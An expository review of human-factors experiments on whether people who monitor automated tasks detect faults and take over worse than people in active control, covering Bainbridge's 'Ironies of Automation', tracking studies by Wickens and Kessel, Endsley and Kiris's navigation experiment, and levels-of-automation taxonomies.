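# Experiments comparing passive monitoring with active control of automated tasks

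## What the experiments compare and what they measure

When a machine takes over a task, the person who used to do it often stays on to monitor the machine. This happens in aircraft, chemical plants, air traffic control and cars with driving assistance. Since the 1970s, psychologists and engineers have tested whether people who monitor a task notice faults more slowly, and handle them worse, than people who do the task themselves. Usually some participants work by hand while others leave some or all of the work to automation, and the experimenter then introduces a fault.

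In a hypothetical chemical plant, two operators are each responsible for the level of liquid in a tank, and both tanks' supply lines start to clog. One operator has been working the inlet valve by hand all morning. She opens it by the usual amount and the level barely responds. The same adjustment worked ten minutes ago, so she suspects the line. The other operator has been watching an automatic controller work his valve. The controller compensates for the clogging by opening the valve wider, so the level stays on target and the display looks normal. The level begins to fall only when the valve is fully open. He switches to manual and throttles the outflow too much, and the level climbs past its target. He then has to work out whether a fault or his correction caused the swing.

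The case is invented, but both of his difficulties come from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper by a psychologist at University College London. Bainbridge describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which mostly means checking that the automation works and taking over when it does not. But operators gain the skill and knowledge needed to take over by doing the task, so the operator now has a job "only possible for someone who is in on-line control". Bainbridge drew on process plants and flight decks and ran no experiment of her own, so laboratory experiments are needed to test whether an operator who watched does worse, and by how much.

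Passive monitoring means watching automation perform a task, with the duty to notice faults or take over. Without that duty, a participant would have very little to do but would lack the very high responsibility of the jobs that the National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) describes. Active control means performing the task oneself by steering, choosing or carrying out the actions. The out-of-the-loop performance problem is slower or poorer detection of faults, or poorer takeover, after a period in which automation did the task. The loop is the cycle of reading a display, acting, and reading the display again to see the effect. The problem is defined by comparison with active control, so a monitor who misses a fault shows it only if a person in active control would have caught that fault. Bainbridge thought that manual operators might be just as poor at noticing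 changes in variables they had no need to read.

### Levels, stages and degree of automation

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of a design standard from the American aviation regulator, defines automation as a device independently performing a function that a person used to perform. This definition fits tasks that are handed over completely. Endsley and Kaber (1999) point out in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* that designers traditionally assigned each task either to the person or to the machine. Most real systems fall somewhere in between, so researchers needed a way to describe how much of a task is automated.

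The level of automation is how much of a given function the machine performs, from none to all. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) introduced the first scale of these levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) reprints a later ten-step version. The table below illustrates each step with a hospital drug infusion.

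| Level | What the computer does | With a drug infusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The doctor picks the treatment and sets the pump |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | The screen lists every suitable treatment |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | The screen lists three |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen names one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The pump starts when the doctor confirms |
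| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The pump starts in a minute unless the doctor cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The pump starts and a message reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The doctor has to look up what the pump did |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The software determines whether a message goes out |
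| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The pump runs with no message and no way to step in |

The scale measures more than one thing. The levels up to 5 divide up the work of choosing, and nothing happens until the doctor acts. At level 6, the infusion goes ahead unless the doctor intervenes. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the doctor is told afterwards. Experimenters seldom need all ten levels. Endsley and Kiris used five in an experiment published in 1995, which Gawron describes as follows: the person decides and acts alone; the system suggests and the person decides and acts; the system decides and acts with the person's agreement; the system decides and acts unless the person vetoes; the system does everything.

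Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, classified automation by which function a machine performs as well as how much of it, because a scale of deciding and acting leaves out much of what machines do, such as gathering information. They separated four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, these stages correspond to alerting a nurse to abnormal symptoms, combining the symptoms into a diagnosis, recommending a treatment and delivering the drug through an automatic pump. Each stage has its own level of automation. For example, software might make the whole diagnosis and leave the treatment entirely to the doctor, or the doctor might diagnose unaided and enter the result so that the software can choose the drug.

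"More automation" can mean that a machine does the same function more completely or that it takes on a further function. Degree of automation combines the two into one ranking. Other things being equal, a system ranks higher if it works at a higher level within a stage, works at a later stage, or combines higher levels with more stages. A system that alerts and diagnoses ranks below one that alerts, diagnoses and recommends treatment. The ranking can't order two systems when one works at a higher level and the other at a later stage, as with software that gives one firm diagnosis but no treatment advice and software that makes no diagnosis but lists possible treatments. It also doesn't measure the size of each step, so the step from alert to diagnosis could matter far less than the step from diagnosis to recommendation and the ranks would be the same. Researchers still need some ordering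 of this kind to test the lumberjack tradeoff, the claim that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails.

At an intermediate level of automation, between manual control and full automation, a person and a machine share a task. Adaptive automation passes a task back and forth between them during the work, so the same person alternates between controlling and monitoring.

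### Noticing a fault and taking over

"Performance when the automation fails" can refer to two quite different outcomes, and it is easy to run them together.

Failure detection is noticing that the automation, or the system it runs, has gone wrong. In the tank example, the line clogs without warning, and an experimenter would record how long the operator takes to report or react to the fault, and how many such faults the operator misses. The experimenter also has to count false alarms, because a participant who reports a fault whenever the needle flickers will catch every fault very quickly.

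Return-to-manual performance is how well a person does the task by hand after the automation has stopped. The controller switches off, perhaps with a message on the screen, and the operator has to keep the tank at its level. The experimenter records how far the level strays, or how long the operator takes to reach a first correct decision. Vigilance matters little because the operator already knows that the automation has stopped, but he needs to know what state the tank is in and how to work the valve.

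A person could do well at detecting a failure and badly at taking over, or the reverse. Someone who is only watching might spot a drifting needle at once and then handle the valve badly, or miss the drift for ten minutes and recover without trouble once told. An experiment that openly withdraws the automation therefore cannot show whether people would have noticed the failure themselves, and one that ends each trial when the participant presses a "fault" button cannot show whether they could have coped with it. This distinction helps explain Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should "fail obviously", because the operator then only has to take over.

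After noticing a failure, an operator has to diagnose it before acting. Slides by SA Technologies, the consultancy of the engineer Mica Endsley, list detecting a system failure and understanding the system's state as separate parts of the out-of-the-loop problem. They also distinguish the state of the system from the state of the automation. That distinction matters in the case of the clogged line, where the controller worked correctly throughout. Switching to manual would have fixed a controller failure, but with a blocked supply line the operator has the same trouble with the valve as the controller did.

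Most studies also record routine performance, which is how well the person and the automation perform together while the automation works. This shows how much the automation helped before it failed, and that benefit has to be weighed against any drop in performance when it failed.

### Measuring what the operator knew

Detection times and takeover errors measure behaviour. To find out what people knew beforehand, experimenters measure situation awareness, which consists of perception of the current elements of a situation, comprehension of what they mean and projection of what will happen next.

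The best-known direct method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, blanks the displays and asks about the current state. For the tank, a perception question might be "What is the level now?", a comprehension question "Is the valve open further than it should be for this level?", and a projection question "If nobody acts, will the level be above or below its target in five minutes?" The experimenter scores the answers against the simulator's record.

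The three kinds of question can give different results, which matters for Bainbridge's argument. She held that a working operator keeps in mind the results of predictions and decisions about the process, rather than raw readings. This picture takes time to build, and she mentions manual operators who come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. Plants sometimes make operators keep a log so that they will pay attention, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. A person monitoring the process might therefore answer the perception question perfectly and be unable to answer the other two. But SAGAT tests what a person can report from memory with the screens blank, so an operator who knows which dial to consult could score poorly and still manage well with the dials in view.

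Many experimenters measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which participants rate a task's mental, physical and time demands and their own performance, effort and frustration.

### What changes between controlling and watching

It would be convenient if moving from active control to passive monitoring changed one thing. It changes at least five.

A person at the controls feels resistance or movement through her hands, which a monitor does not. She also learns something from every input, because she knows what she did and sees the result. A monitor sees the result but does not always know what the machine did to cause it. Bainbridge adds that a practised operator can act without waiting to see each result, whereas one who has lost the skill must wait for the feedback and then interpret it.

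The person monitoring may also stop choosing the action, which is a separate loss from no longer carrying it out. A person can choose a treatment and let a pump deliver it, or push a lever by following an on-screen instruction. Bainbridge expected people following advice to react more slowly, and in a less integrated way, than people who work out the sequence for themselves. Researchers who think choosing is the important part often cite the generation effect, in which people remember material they have produced better than material they have read or been given.

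Automation usually reduces workload, but it is hard to predict whether this will help or hurt monitoring. Participants could use their spare attention to check more instruments, or their attention could drift. Bainbridge, relying on earlier vigilance research, held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. If she is right, a twenty-minute session and a two-hour session test different things. Monitoring can also add to workload, since a participant who still makes every decision and then compares it with the computer's has more to do than before.

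Control and monitoring also differ in where people look. People controlling a task have to read certain displays, while people monitoring it can look elsewhere and may become complacent, checking reliable automation less often than the task requires. Where a fault appears can therefore determine the result of the comparison. If it appears on a dial that the manual group had to read anyway, that group has an advantage that doesn't come from understanding the system better.

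Practice also matters, on two timescales. Over months or years, skilled operators who only monitor may lose their fine timing. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators whom later generations could not replace. Students who learned a laboratory task that morning have no such skill to lose. But the manual group can get an hour more training than the monitoring group during the session, so a later difference in takeover may reflect that extra practice.

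Each experimental design separates some of these changes but not others. A tracking experiment can show the monitor the same display as someone steering, but the monitor still loses both the feel of the stick and the choice of movement. A system that lets people choose an action and then carries it out for them separates the choice from the physical control. Giving both groups a second task brings their workloads closer, but it also gives the monitors somewhere else to look. People who follow GPS directions on foot still walk and see the streets, but they no longer choose where to turn, so they lose much of their reason to look around.

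## Tracking experiments on detecting faults by steering or by watching

In a tracking task, a person uses a stick to keep a cursor on a target that moves around a screen. The task works well for comparing active control with passive monitoring because an autopilot can do the same steering while the person only watches the same screen. Without warning, the experimenter changes how the cursor responds to the stick, and the person presses a trigger when they notice.

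Engineers call the rule that links the stick to the cursor the system dynamics. This rule can change in gain, which is how strongly the cursor responds to a given push, or in order. In a first-order system, the stick sets the cursor's speed, so the cursor stops when the stick returns to the centre. In a second-order system, the stick sets the cursor's acceleration, so the cursor keeps moving after the stick returns to the centre, and the person has to push the other way to stop it.

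Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection of Dynamic System Failures*, used a mixture of the two, which they wrote as

(1 − a)/s + a/s²

Here 1/s means the computer adds up the stick's position over time once, 1/s² means it does so twice, and a is the weight of the second-order part. The cursor's speed is therefore (1 − a) times the stick's present position, plus a times its accumulated position. Normally a was 0.3, and in a failure it jumped to 0.9. If someone holds the stick one unit to the right for a second and then lets it return to the centre, the cursor normally starts at a speed of 0.7, reaches 1.0, and drifts on at 0.3 after the release. After a failure it starts at 0.1, reaches 1.0, and drifts on at 0.9, so it is sluggish at first and then runs past the target.

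A person watching can see the fault only as a growing gap between cursor and target. A person steering also finds that her usual movements no longer work, and she feels her hand start to make faster corrections. The stick's spring is the same as before, so she is feeling a change in her own behaviour.

### Opposite results from a tracking task and a landing simulator

Young (1969), in *On Adaptive Manual Control*, introduced changes of gain and order into a single-axis tracking task. Wickens and Kessel report that his monitors took two to five times as long to detect these changes as the people who were steering. But the monitors watched a display that another person was controlling. When that person adapted to a change, the visible error shrank, which may explain some of the monitors' delay.

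Ephrath and Curry (1977) found the reverse with pilots. In their experiment, described in Gawron's review of research on failure detection, *Is Something Wrong?* (2019), 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft in zero-zero conditions, meaning no usable view outside. The autopilot controlled the lateral axis, the longitudinal axis, both, or neither, and the experimenters also varied the wind. A failure could appear in either axis. The pilots detected failures significantly faster in an axis the autopilot was flying, and they missed failures only in an axis they were flying by hand.

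One difference between the two experiments is workload. Flying an approach by hand in gusty wind is demanding and may leave a pilot little attention for detecting faults. Wickens and Kessel designed their experiment to test this.

### Faster responses but fewer detections

Their participants were five male students taking flight training at the University of Illinois, each of whom both steered and monitored. The experimenters adjusted the autopilot's time delay for each student until it tracked about as accurately as he did. Unlike the human controller in Young's experiment, this autopilot did not adapt when the dynamics changed, so the error stayed visible. Each trial lasted 150 seconds and contained about five failures. Pressing the trigger restored the normal dynamics, and unreported failures ended after six seconds.

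All five students detected failures faster when steering, and the difference was statistically very reliable. However, they also detected fewer failures when steering. The table gives the results for trials without a side task, with averages calculated from the individual figures.

| Participant | Steering: failures detected | Steering: false alarms | Watching: failures detected | Watching: false alarms |
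|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41% | 7% | 73% | 13% |
| B | 77% | 5% | 83% | 12% |
| C | 47% | 27% | 53% | 28% |
| D | 27% | 11% | 53% | 12% |
| E | 50% | 8% | 83% | 6% |
| Average | 48% | 12% | 69% | 14% |

A response counted as a detection if it came within six seconds of a failure. The experimenters divided the rest of each trial into six-second intervals and calculated the false-alarm rate as the number of false alarms per interval. Students could gain speed by pressing at the slightest wobble, so Wickens and Kessel combined the detection and false-alarm rates into one accuracy score, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, and plotted it against detection time.

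The students' greater speed when steering doesn't seem to have come from pressing on weaker evidence. If it had, both detections and false alarms should have gone up. Instead, detections went down, and so did false alarms for four of the five students.

Another problem is that the detection times leave out missed failures. If students who were steering caught the obvious failures at once and missed the subtle ones, their average time would be misleadingly fast. Wickens and Kessel plotted how detections built up after a failure. When the students were steering, detections accumulated steeply for a little over a second and then much more slowly. When they were watching, the rate was steadier. This pattern is consistent with a real early advantage for steering that watching later made up.

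Some of the misses may also have been harmless. A person who adapts well to the new dynamics removes the error from the screen, which was the best visual sign that anything had changed. Wickens and Kessel mention that an earlier researcher, McDonnell, had noticed people adapting to a change without detecting it. When detection is scored by trigger presses, such a person is counted as having failed, even though the cursor is where it should be.

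The experimenters varied workload by adding a side task in which the student used his left hand to keep a second, unstable cursor centred. The side task made detection slower and less accurate in both conditions. Making the side task harder worsened the steering but had little effect on detection. The advantage of steering in detection speed did not shrink under the extra load, which counts against workload as the explanation for the pilots' results.

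### Separate groups, and what carries over

Because the same students did both jobs, what they learned by steering could have helped them when they watched. In the conference paper *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens separated the jobs. They split 18 male students into three groups and had them do one job at a time, for three days each. One group steered and then monitored, another monitored and then steered, and the last monitored throughout.

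In the first three days, the students who steered were both faster and more accurate than those who monitored. Kessel and Wickens combined the two measures into one score by multiplying the accuracy score by ten and subtracting the detection time in seconds, so a gain of 0.1 in accuracy offsets a delay of one second. On this score, the advantage of steering was about five times as large as in the earlier experiment. They concede that the units are somewhat arbitrary, but the choice doesn't affect which group scored higher, because steering was better on both measures.

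The gap grew because the students who steered did better than in the earlier experiment, while the monitors did about the same. Kessel and Wickens think that switching between jobs had taught the earlier students to rely on what they saw and neglect what they felt. Practice could also have contributed, since students in the new experiment did 15 trials a day in one job, compared with six a day in each job before. But the monitors got the same extra practice and did not improve.

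The second three days tested transfer. Students who had steered first were then better at detecting failures as monitors than students who were new to monitoring. The group that monitored throughout gained nothing from its first three days, so getting used to the laboratory does not alone explain the difference. Students who had monitored first had an advantage on their first day of steering, but it was gone by the next day, and the overall difference was not statistically reliable. The journal version, *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982), also reports transfer only from steering to monitoring.

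This gives some experimental support to Bainbridge's worry about plants that rely on the skills of former manual operators. The support is modest because each group had only six students with three days of manual experience, whereas Bainbridge had careers of manual work in mind. In the second three days, when both groups had done both jobs, the students who were now steering still detected failures better than those who were now monitoring. The advantage therefore depends partly on having steered before and partly on steering at the time.

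### Do the hands carry the information?

Wickens and Kessel explain the second part by proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are and how they are moving. On this account, a person who is steering feels her corrections change within a second or two of the failure. This gives her evidence that a monitor lacks, though it fades once she has adapted.

Their 1977 data fit the account. Hand speed rose after a failure and before the average detection, and faster hand movement went with earlier detection. The steep early rise in detections also came at about the time the account predicted. But the correlations were weak, and even for people who were steering, the error on the screen was the best predictor of detection time.

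Side tasks offer another test. If people who steer detect failures partly by hand, a side task that occupies the hands should interfere with them more than a mental one, and the reverse should hold for people who watch. Gawron reports that Wickens and Kessel found this pattern in 1980. Mental arithmetic impaired detection by people who watched, but a second tracking task did not, while people who steered did worse when the side task was tracking. The earlier experiments fit the pattern less well. In 1977 the second tracking task had impaired people who watched too. In the transfer experiment it didn't affect them for the first three days, but then impaired them as much as it impaired people who steered. A second tracking task could also impair detection by people who steer for a reason unrelated to feeling, because it makes their steering worse and a failure is harder to spot among their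 own errors.

The most direct test went against the hypothesis. Gawron reports that Kessel and Wickens compared a joystick that had 520 grams of resistance with one that had none. They expected detection to be worse without the resistance, but it was not. This makes it unlikely that the force against the hand matters much. It doesn't rule out proprioception, because a person moving a free stick can still feel where her hand is and how fast it is moving.

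She could also notice the failure without any feeling in her hand, by comparing the cursor's movement on the screen with the movement she intended. None of these experiments separates knowing one's own commands from feeling one's own movements.

The transfer result also limits how much the feel of the control can explain. Monitors do not hold a working control, so whatever former controllers brought to monitoring must have been something they could use by eye. Kessel and Wickens concluded in 1982 that monitors with manual experience rely on different perceptual cues from monitors without it. Steering may have taught the former controllers which cursor movements are normal.

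### Why the pilots did better as monitors

Young and Ephrath, whose earlier results conflicted, took up the question together in *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures* (Ephrath and Young, 1981). The two main possible explanations for the conflict are workload and the type of fault.

Workload is the more popular explanation. Gawron quotes Rouse (1981), who suggested that controlling helps if it provides cues to the failure and leaves the person enough spare capacity to use them, and that otherwise it just takes attention away from detection. Sheridan had similarly advised in 1976 that the machine should steer if steering would keep the person from looking at other displays that show important signs of failure. Gawron observes that manual control did better in the simple task and automatic control in the complex one.

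This is plausible, but the experiments that measured or varied workload don't support it well. Wickens and Kessel gave their students a side task, and steering kept its advantage. Ephrath and Curry separated the effect of workload from the effect of controlling or monitoring, and found that controlling or monitoring mattered more. Sources also disagree about when workload was highest. Gawron writes that the pilots' workload rose as the autopilot did more, but Ephrath and Curry write in their abstract that it was highest when the pilot was actively in the loop. A side task on a small screen may be much less demanding than a blind landing, so a threshold above the workload the students experienced remains possible.

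The type of fault seems a better explanation. In the tracking experiments, the fault changed how the controls worked, so the person had to steer differently. Wickens and Kessel, working from a 1975 report by Ephrath, describe the landing-simulator fault as a gradual displacement of the flight path. The aircraft still responded normally to the controls, so the pilot could feel little or nothing of the fault through them. A pilot flying by hand in gusts may also correct a slow drift without thinking about it, as he would correct for the wind. An autopilot that does not adapt leaves the drift visible on the instruments to the person monitoring.

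If this is right, active control helps people notice that a system has begun to respond differently, but may make it harder to notice that something is slowly pushing the system off course. However, the explanation came after the results, and the two experiments differed in their participants, displays and number of axes. A fair test would give the same people both types of fault at the same workload.

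### Limits of the tracking design

Because pressing the trigger ended the fault, these experiments measure failure detection and leave return-to-manual performance untouched.

The faults were also frequent, at about one every 30 seconds, and the students had practised on them and knew they were coming, so they had no time to become complacent. A driver supervising a car that steers itself could go months without a fault, and the disadvantage of monitoring might be much larger under those conditions than in the laboratory.

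Tracking involves few decisions beyond which way to push and how hard, so we can't infer from the results whether someone who approves a computer's plan will notice a flaw in it more slowly than someone who made the plan.

The autopilot in the Illinois experiments never failed, but kept steering by its usual rule while the system it controlled changed. Gawron describes a 1968 simulator study by Vreuls and colleagues in which the autopilot did fail, during final approaches. Pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which it went dead and five of 216 in which it slowly drifted off. Without a caution light, they took about 16 seconds on average to detect the dead autopilot and about seven to detect the drifting one. A dead autopilot can leave the aircraft on course for a while, with the instruments showing nothing wrong. Both averages exceed the six seconds the Illinois students had before the computer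 removed the fault.

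## The navigation experiment with a failing expert system

Choosing a route requires no manual skill, so an experiment that automates the choice can test whether monitoring causes problems when the feel of a control plays no part. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people car navigation problems and a computer adviser, and varied how much of the decision-making was automated. The adviser then failed, and the participants had to choose for themselves. They decided more slowly if the adviser had been making the decisions, and they had also understood the situation less well during that time.

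### Five ways to choose a route

The adviser was an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a case and recommends an answer. Two years earlier, Endsley and Kiris (1993), in *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft*, had tested how such a program should display confidence levels for its advice, using a set of aircraft problems and six driving problems.

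In one of the driving problems, a driver who is running late reaches the outskirts of a town and can afford only four gallons of fuel. The freeway would take 2 hours 10 minutes and 4.2 gallons, a two-lane highway 2 hours 30 minutes and 3.2 gallons, and a one-lane main road 3 hours 5 minutes and 3.0 gallons. The program gives the highway a 63% probability of being the best choice, the freeway 25% and the main road 12%. The highway is the sensible answer because the freeway uses more fuel than he can afford, and the main road takes 35 minutes longer than the highway but saves only 0.2 gallons.

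This problem shows what each level of control leaves for the person to do, though the problems in the 1995 experiment may have been worded differently. The table's levels follow Gawron's description of that experiment.

| Level of control | What the expert system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Nothing | Compares the routes and takes one |
| System suggests | Recommends the highway | Compares the routes, weighs the advice and takes one |
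| System acts with agreement | Picks the highway and waits | Agrees or refuses |
| System acts unless vetoed | Picks the highway and goes ahead | Can stop it |
| Full automation | Picks the highway and goes ahead | Watches |

The biggest change comes in the middle of the table, where the person no longer makes the choice but accepts or rejects it. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997), use the term "passive information processor" for someone who follows another controller's actions in order to accept or reject them. By this definition, a person who only has to agree is passive, even though nothing happens without her consent.

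However, people working at the same level of automation may do the task differently. Someone asked to agree with the program could work out her own answer first and compare the two, or she could click "yes" without thinking. In the 1993 experiment, participants who saw the program's probabilities but still chose for themselves were no more likely to pick its best option than participants who saw none. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people had used the advice indirectly, alongside their own reasoning. This suggests that receiving a recommendation doesn't by itself make someone passive.

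### Slower decisions and poorer understanding

Endsley and Kiris found that after the expert system failed, participants who had been working with automation took longer to make decisions than those who had been choosing manually. On SAGAT questions, which tested what participants knew, people working with automation did about as well on perception as people working manually, but worse on comprehension. In the route problem, a perception question might be "How much fuel does the freeway take?" and a comprehension question might be "Which of these routes do you have the resources to take?"

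The intermediate levels fell between the extremes. Full automation produced a larger delay and a larger loss of awareness than the levels at which the person still had some part in the decision. This is a reason to keep people involved in deciding, but it doesn't establish that each increase in automation makes the delay or the loss of awareness worse. The average for the intermediate levels would also fall between the extremes if there were a single large drop at the point where people stop choosing.

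The paper's abstract gives no figures for these effects. It reports slower decisions after the failure but mentions no loss of accuracy, possibly because the problems were easy. In 1993, students chose something other than the best option in only 8.8% of the driving problems and Air Force pilots in 4.6%, compared with 42.0% and 23.0% of the aircraft problems. If the 1995 problems were about as easy as those driving problems, a person who lost track of one could take a few more seconds and still get it right. The same confusion on a harder problem might produce a wrong answer.

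How much a delay matters depends on its size and the situation. A five-second delay doesn't matter to a driver planning the trip at home, but it could make a driver on the freeway miss the exit.

Decision times can also change for reasons unrelated to being out of the loop. In 1993, participants took 10.0 seconds on average when the program gave its confidence as high, medium or low, 14.7 seconds when it gave percentages, and 12.9 seconds when it gave no confidence information. The statistical test treated 1,425 answers from 90 people as independent, so these differences are less certain than the test suggests. If the wording of the advice can change decision time by several seconds, removing the advice might too, so some of the delay after the 1995 failure could come from participants getting used to a screen without a recommendation.

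### Why intact perception matters

Endsley and Kiris considered several possible explanations. Operators might lose their skills. They might also lose situation awareness because they stop paying attention, get different feedback, or take in information passively instead of working with it.

Lost skill is an unlikely explanation here because the session was short, and so is changed feedback, because choosing a route doesn't depend on the feel of a control at any level of automation.

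Inattention is a more plausible explanation for the loss of awareness, but it does not fit the results. Participants who stopped reading the problems because they knew the program would choose the route would have missed the facts as well as their meaning, and these participants had not missed the facts. Endsley and Kiris therefore concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was "most likely responsible".

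The route problem shows how this could work. To choose for himself, the driver has to compare the 4.2 gallons the freeway needs with the four he can use, and reject it. He then has to decide whether saving a fifth of a gallon is worth another 35 minutes. When he chooses the highway, he knows that fuel rules out one route and time rules out the other. Someone watching the program can read the same numbers and see it select the highway without making either comparison. If the program then fails, he still has to make both. The generation effect is one possible explanation for why the driver who chose for himself would also remember his conclusions better.

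Endsley and Kiris had already warned in 1993 that if a cockpit system resolves uncertainty for the pilot, he may lose information about the situation and his options that he needs later in the flight.

Accidents usually mix inattention with poor understanding. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a set of slides from 2000, Endsley discusses the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The crew wanted to fly to a navigation beacon called Rozo, which their map marked with an R. They typed "R" into the flight computer, but in its database that letter stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned away from Cali. The crew took over a minute to notice, then spent several minutes trying to work out what had happened. Endsley attributes the first delay to a failure to monitor and the second to a loss of understanding. But the pilots were also busy with other tasks and had a confusing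 display, so the case can't show the effect of passive processing alone, which the navigation experiment was meant to isolate.

### Could the questions have produced the pattern?

The argument depends on the perception questions being able to reveal inattention. If a quick glance at the screen were enough to answer them, people who paid little attention would have passed too. Questions too hard for anyone, such as whether the highway takes 3.2 or 3.4 gallons, would also fail to reveal inattention, because the manual participants would do as badly as everyone else.

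A statistically significant drop in comprehension scores and a nonsignificant drop in perception scores are not enough to show that automation affects the two differently. For example, if automation lowered perception scores from 90% to 84% and comprehension scores from 70% to 58% (invented figures), the 12-point drop might be significant in a small experiment and the six-point drop might not. To show that the effects differ, the experimenter has to test the difference between the drops, and that six-point difference could easily be due to chance. Even a reliable difference would be hard to interpret if one set of questions was more sensitive. A better test would use perception and comprehension questions that distracted people get wrong equally often, and then see whether automation still affects only comprehension.

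Comprehension questions may also favour the manual participants. They have just chosen a route, so they have already worked out which routes they can afford and only need to remember the answer. Participants who were watching have to work it out with the screen blank. This difference is real, and the passive-processing account predicts it. But as with any SAGAT score, the watchers' poor results may overstate how unprepared they were to take over with the figures in view.

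Even if perception was intact, participants could have been inattentive in another way. A participant who trusted the program to choose could read every number without making an effort to think about any of them. He would then do well on perception questions and badly on comprehension questions. Complacency and passive processing both predict this result, but they suggest different remedies. If the problem is effort, warning participants that the program makes mistakes, or paying them for good answers, might restore understanding without changing who makes the decision. If people have to make the decision in order to understand it, warnings and payments should help much less.

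The short exposure also limits the argument. Participants faced one new problem after another, so they always had something to read, unlike the operators Bainbridge worried about, who watch for long periods while very little happens. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people can lose understanding while still paying attention, but it gives little reason to think that inattention is unimportant in jobs where people monitor for hours.

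### Does poor understanding slow the decision?

Endsley and Kiris report that low situation awareness "corresponded with" slower decisions after the failure. The experimenters set the level of control, so it is reasonable to think that automation affected both awareness and decision time, but this doesn't show that one caused the other.

The main rival explanation is the extra practice that manual participants get during the session. They learn, for example, to look for the fuel limit first. Participants under full automation have solved no route problems themselves, so when the program fails, they would probably be slower on the next one even if they had understood the previous ones perfectly. If practice is the cause, the intermediate levels should also fall between the extremes, because people at those levels still do some of the comparing. So the ordering of the levels fits the practice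 and awareness explanations equally well.

Whether earlier awareness could help depends on how the problems are connected. A person doesn't need to have understood the last problem to solve the next if each is a separate choice with all the figures on the screen. But if the problems make up a single trip, with fuel running down and an appointment getting closer, someone who has lost track will have to catch up before deciding. An operator taking over a chemical plant also has to catch up, because the plant's condition depends on what happened before he took over.

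Further tests could separate these explanations. An experimenter could give everyone the same amount of manual practice immediately before the failure, or could ask people under full automation to explain each of the program's choices, so that they understand more without making any more decisions. If poor understanding causes the delay, the explanations should shorten it. Comparing people within a single level of control would also help. If awareness matters, the people who scored worst on comprehension under full automation should also have been the slowest to decide when it stopped.

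Because the participants knew that the expert system had failed, the experiment measures return-to-manual performance, not failure detection. The passive-processing account suggests that they might have missed an error if the program had kept running and recommended the freeway. To spot it, they would have had to check the recommendation against the four-gallon limit, a comparison they had no need to make.

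### Repetitions and related results

No one seems to have repeated the experiment with the same kind of problem, the same five levels and the same questions. Manzey and colleagues, in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), cite it for the idea that a medium degree of automation keeps the operator in the loop. They add that only a few studies had systematically tested the effects of degree of automation, with somewhat mixed results. Endsley's later experiments with Kaber used a different task, clearing moving targets from a screen.

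An experiment on ship navigation offers a closer comparison on situation awareness. The researchers gave SAGAT questions to Chinese and European helmsmen who were either steering by hand or using an autopilot, under high or low workload. The autopilot and high workload each reduced situation awareness, and their effects added together. Projection suffered more than perception and comprehension. Like Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment, this suggests that automation does not harm all parts of awareness equally. But Endsley and Kiris base their argument on a contrast between perception and comprehension, and the evidence for that contrast still comes mainly from their one experiment.

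## Dynamic control experiments with graded levels of automation

Endsley and Kiris varied only who chose the route. In most jobs, an operator watches displays, thinks of possible actions, picks one and carries it out, and a computer could take over or share any of these parts. Endsley and David Kaber later studied such combinations to learn which parts of a task a computer can take over without leaving the person unprepared to intervene.

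Kaber and Endsley argued for intermediate levels of automation in 1997. Like Bainbridge, they objected to automating everything possible and leaving the operator to watch. They reasoned that an operator who keeps part of the planning or the action should stay more alert and keep better track of the system, and that the computer can still relieve her of some of the work. This argument doesn't establish which part she should keep.

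### The ten levels

The taxonomy in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* divides a task into four functions: monitoring (scanning displays to check the system's state), generating options or strategies, selecting one, and implementing it. Each level of automation assigns these functions to the person, the computer or both.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
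|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual Control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action Support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch Processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared Control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision Support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended Decision Making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid System | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
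| 8. Automated Decision Making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory Control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full Automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

In *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation*, a 2000 report to NASA, Kaber matched five of these levels of automation to the automatic flight systems of the MD-11 airliner. Batch Processing resembled setting a speed, heading and altitude for the aircraft to hold. Decision Support resembled programming a flight plan into the flight computer, and Supervisory Control resembled fully automatic flight that the pilot could interrupt to enter a new plan.

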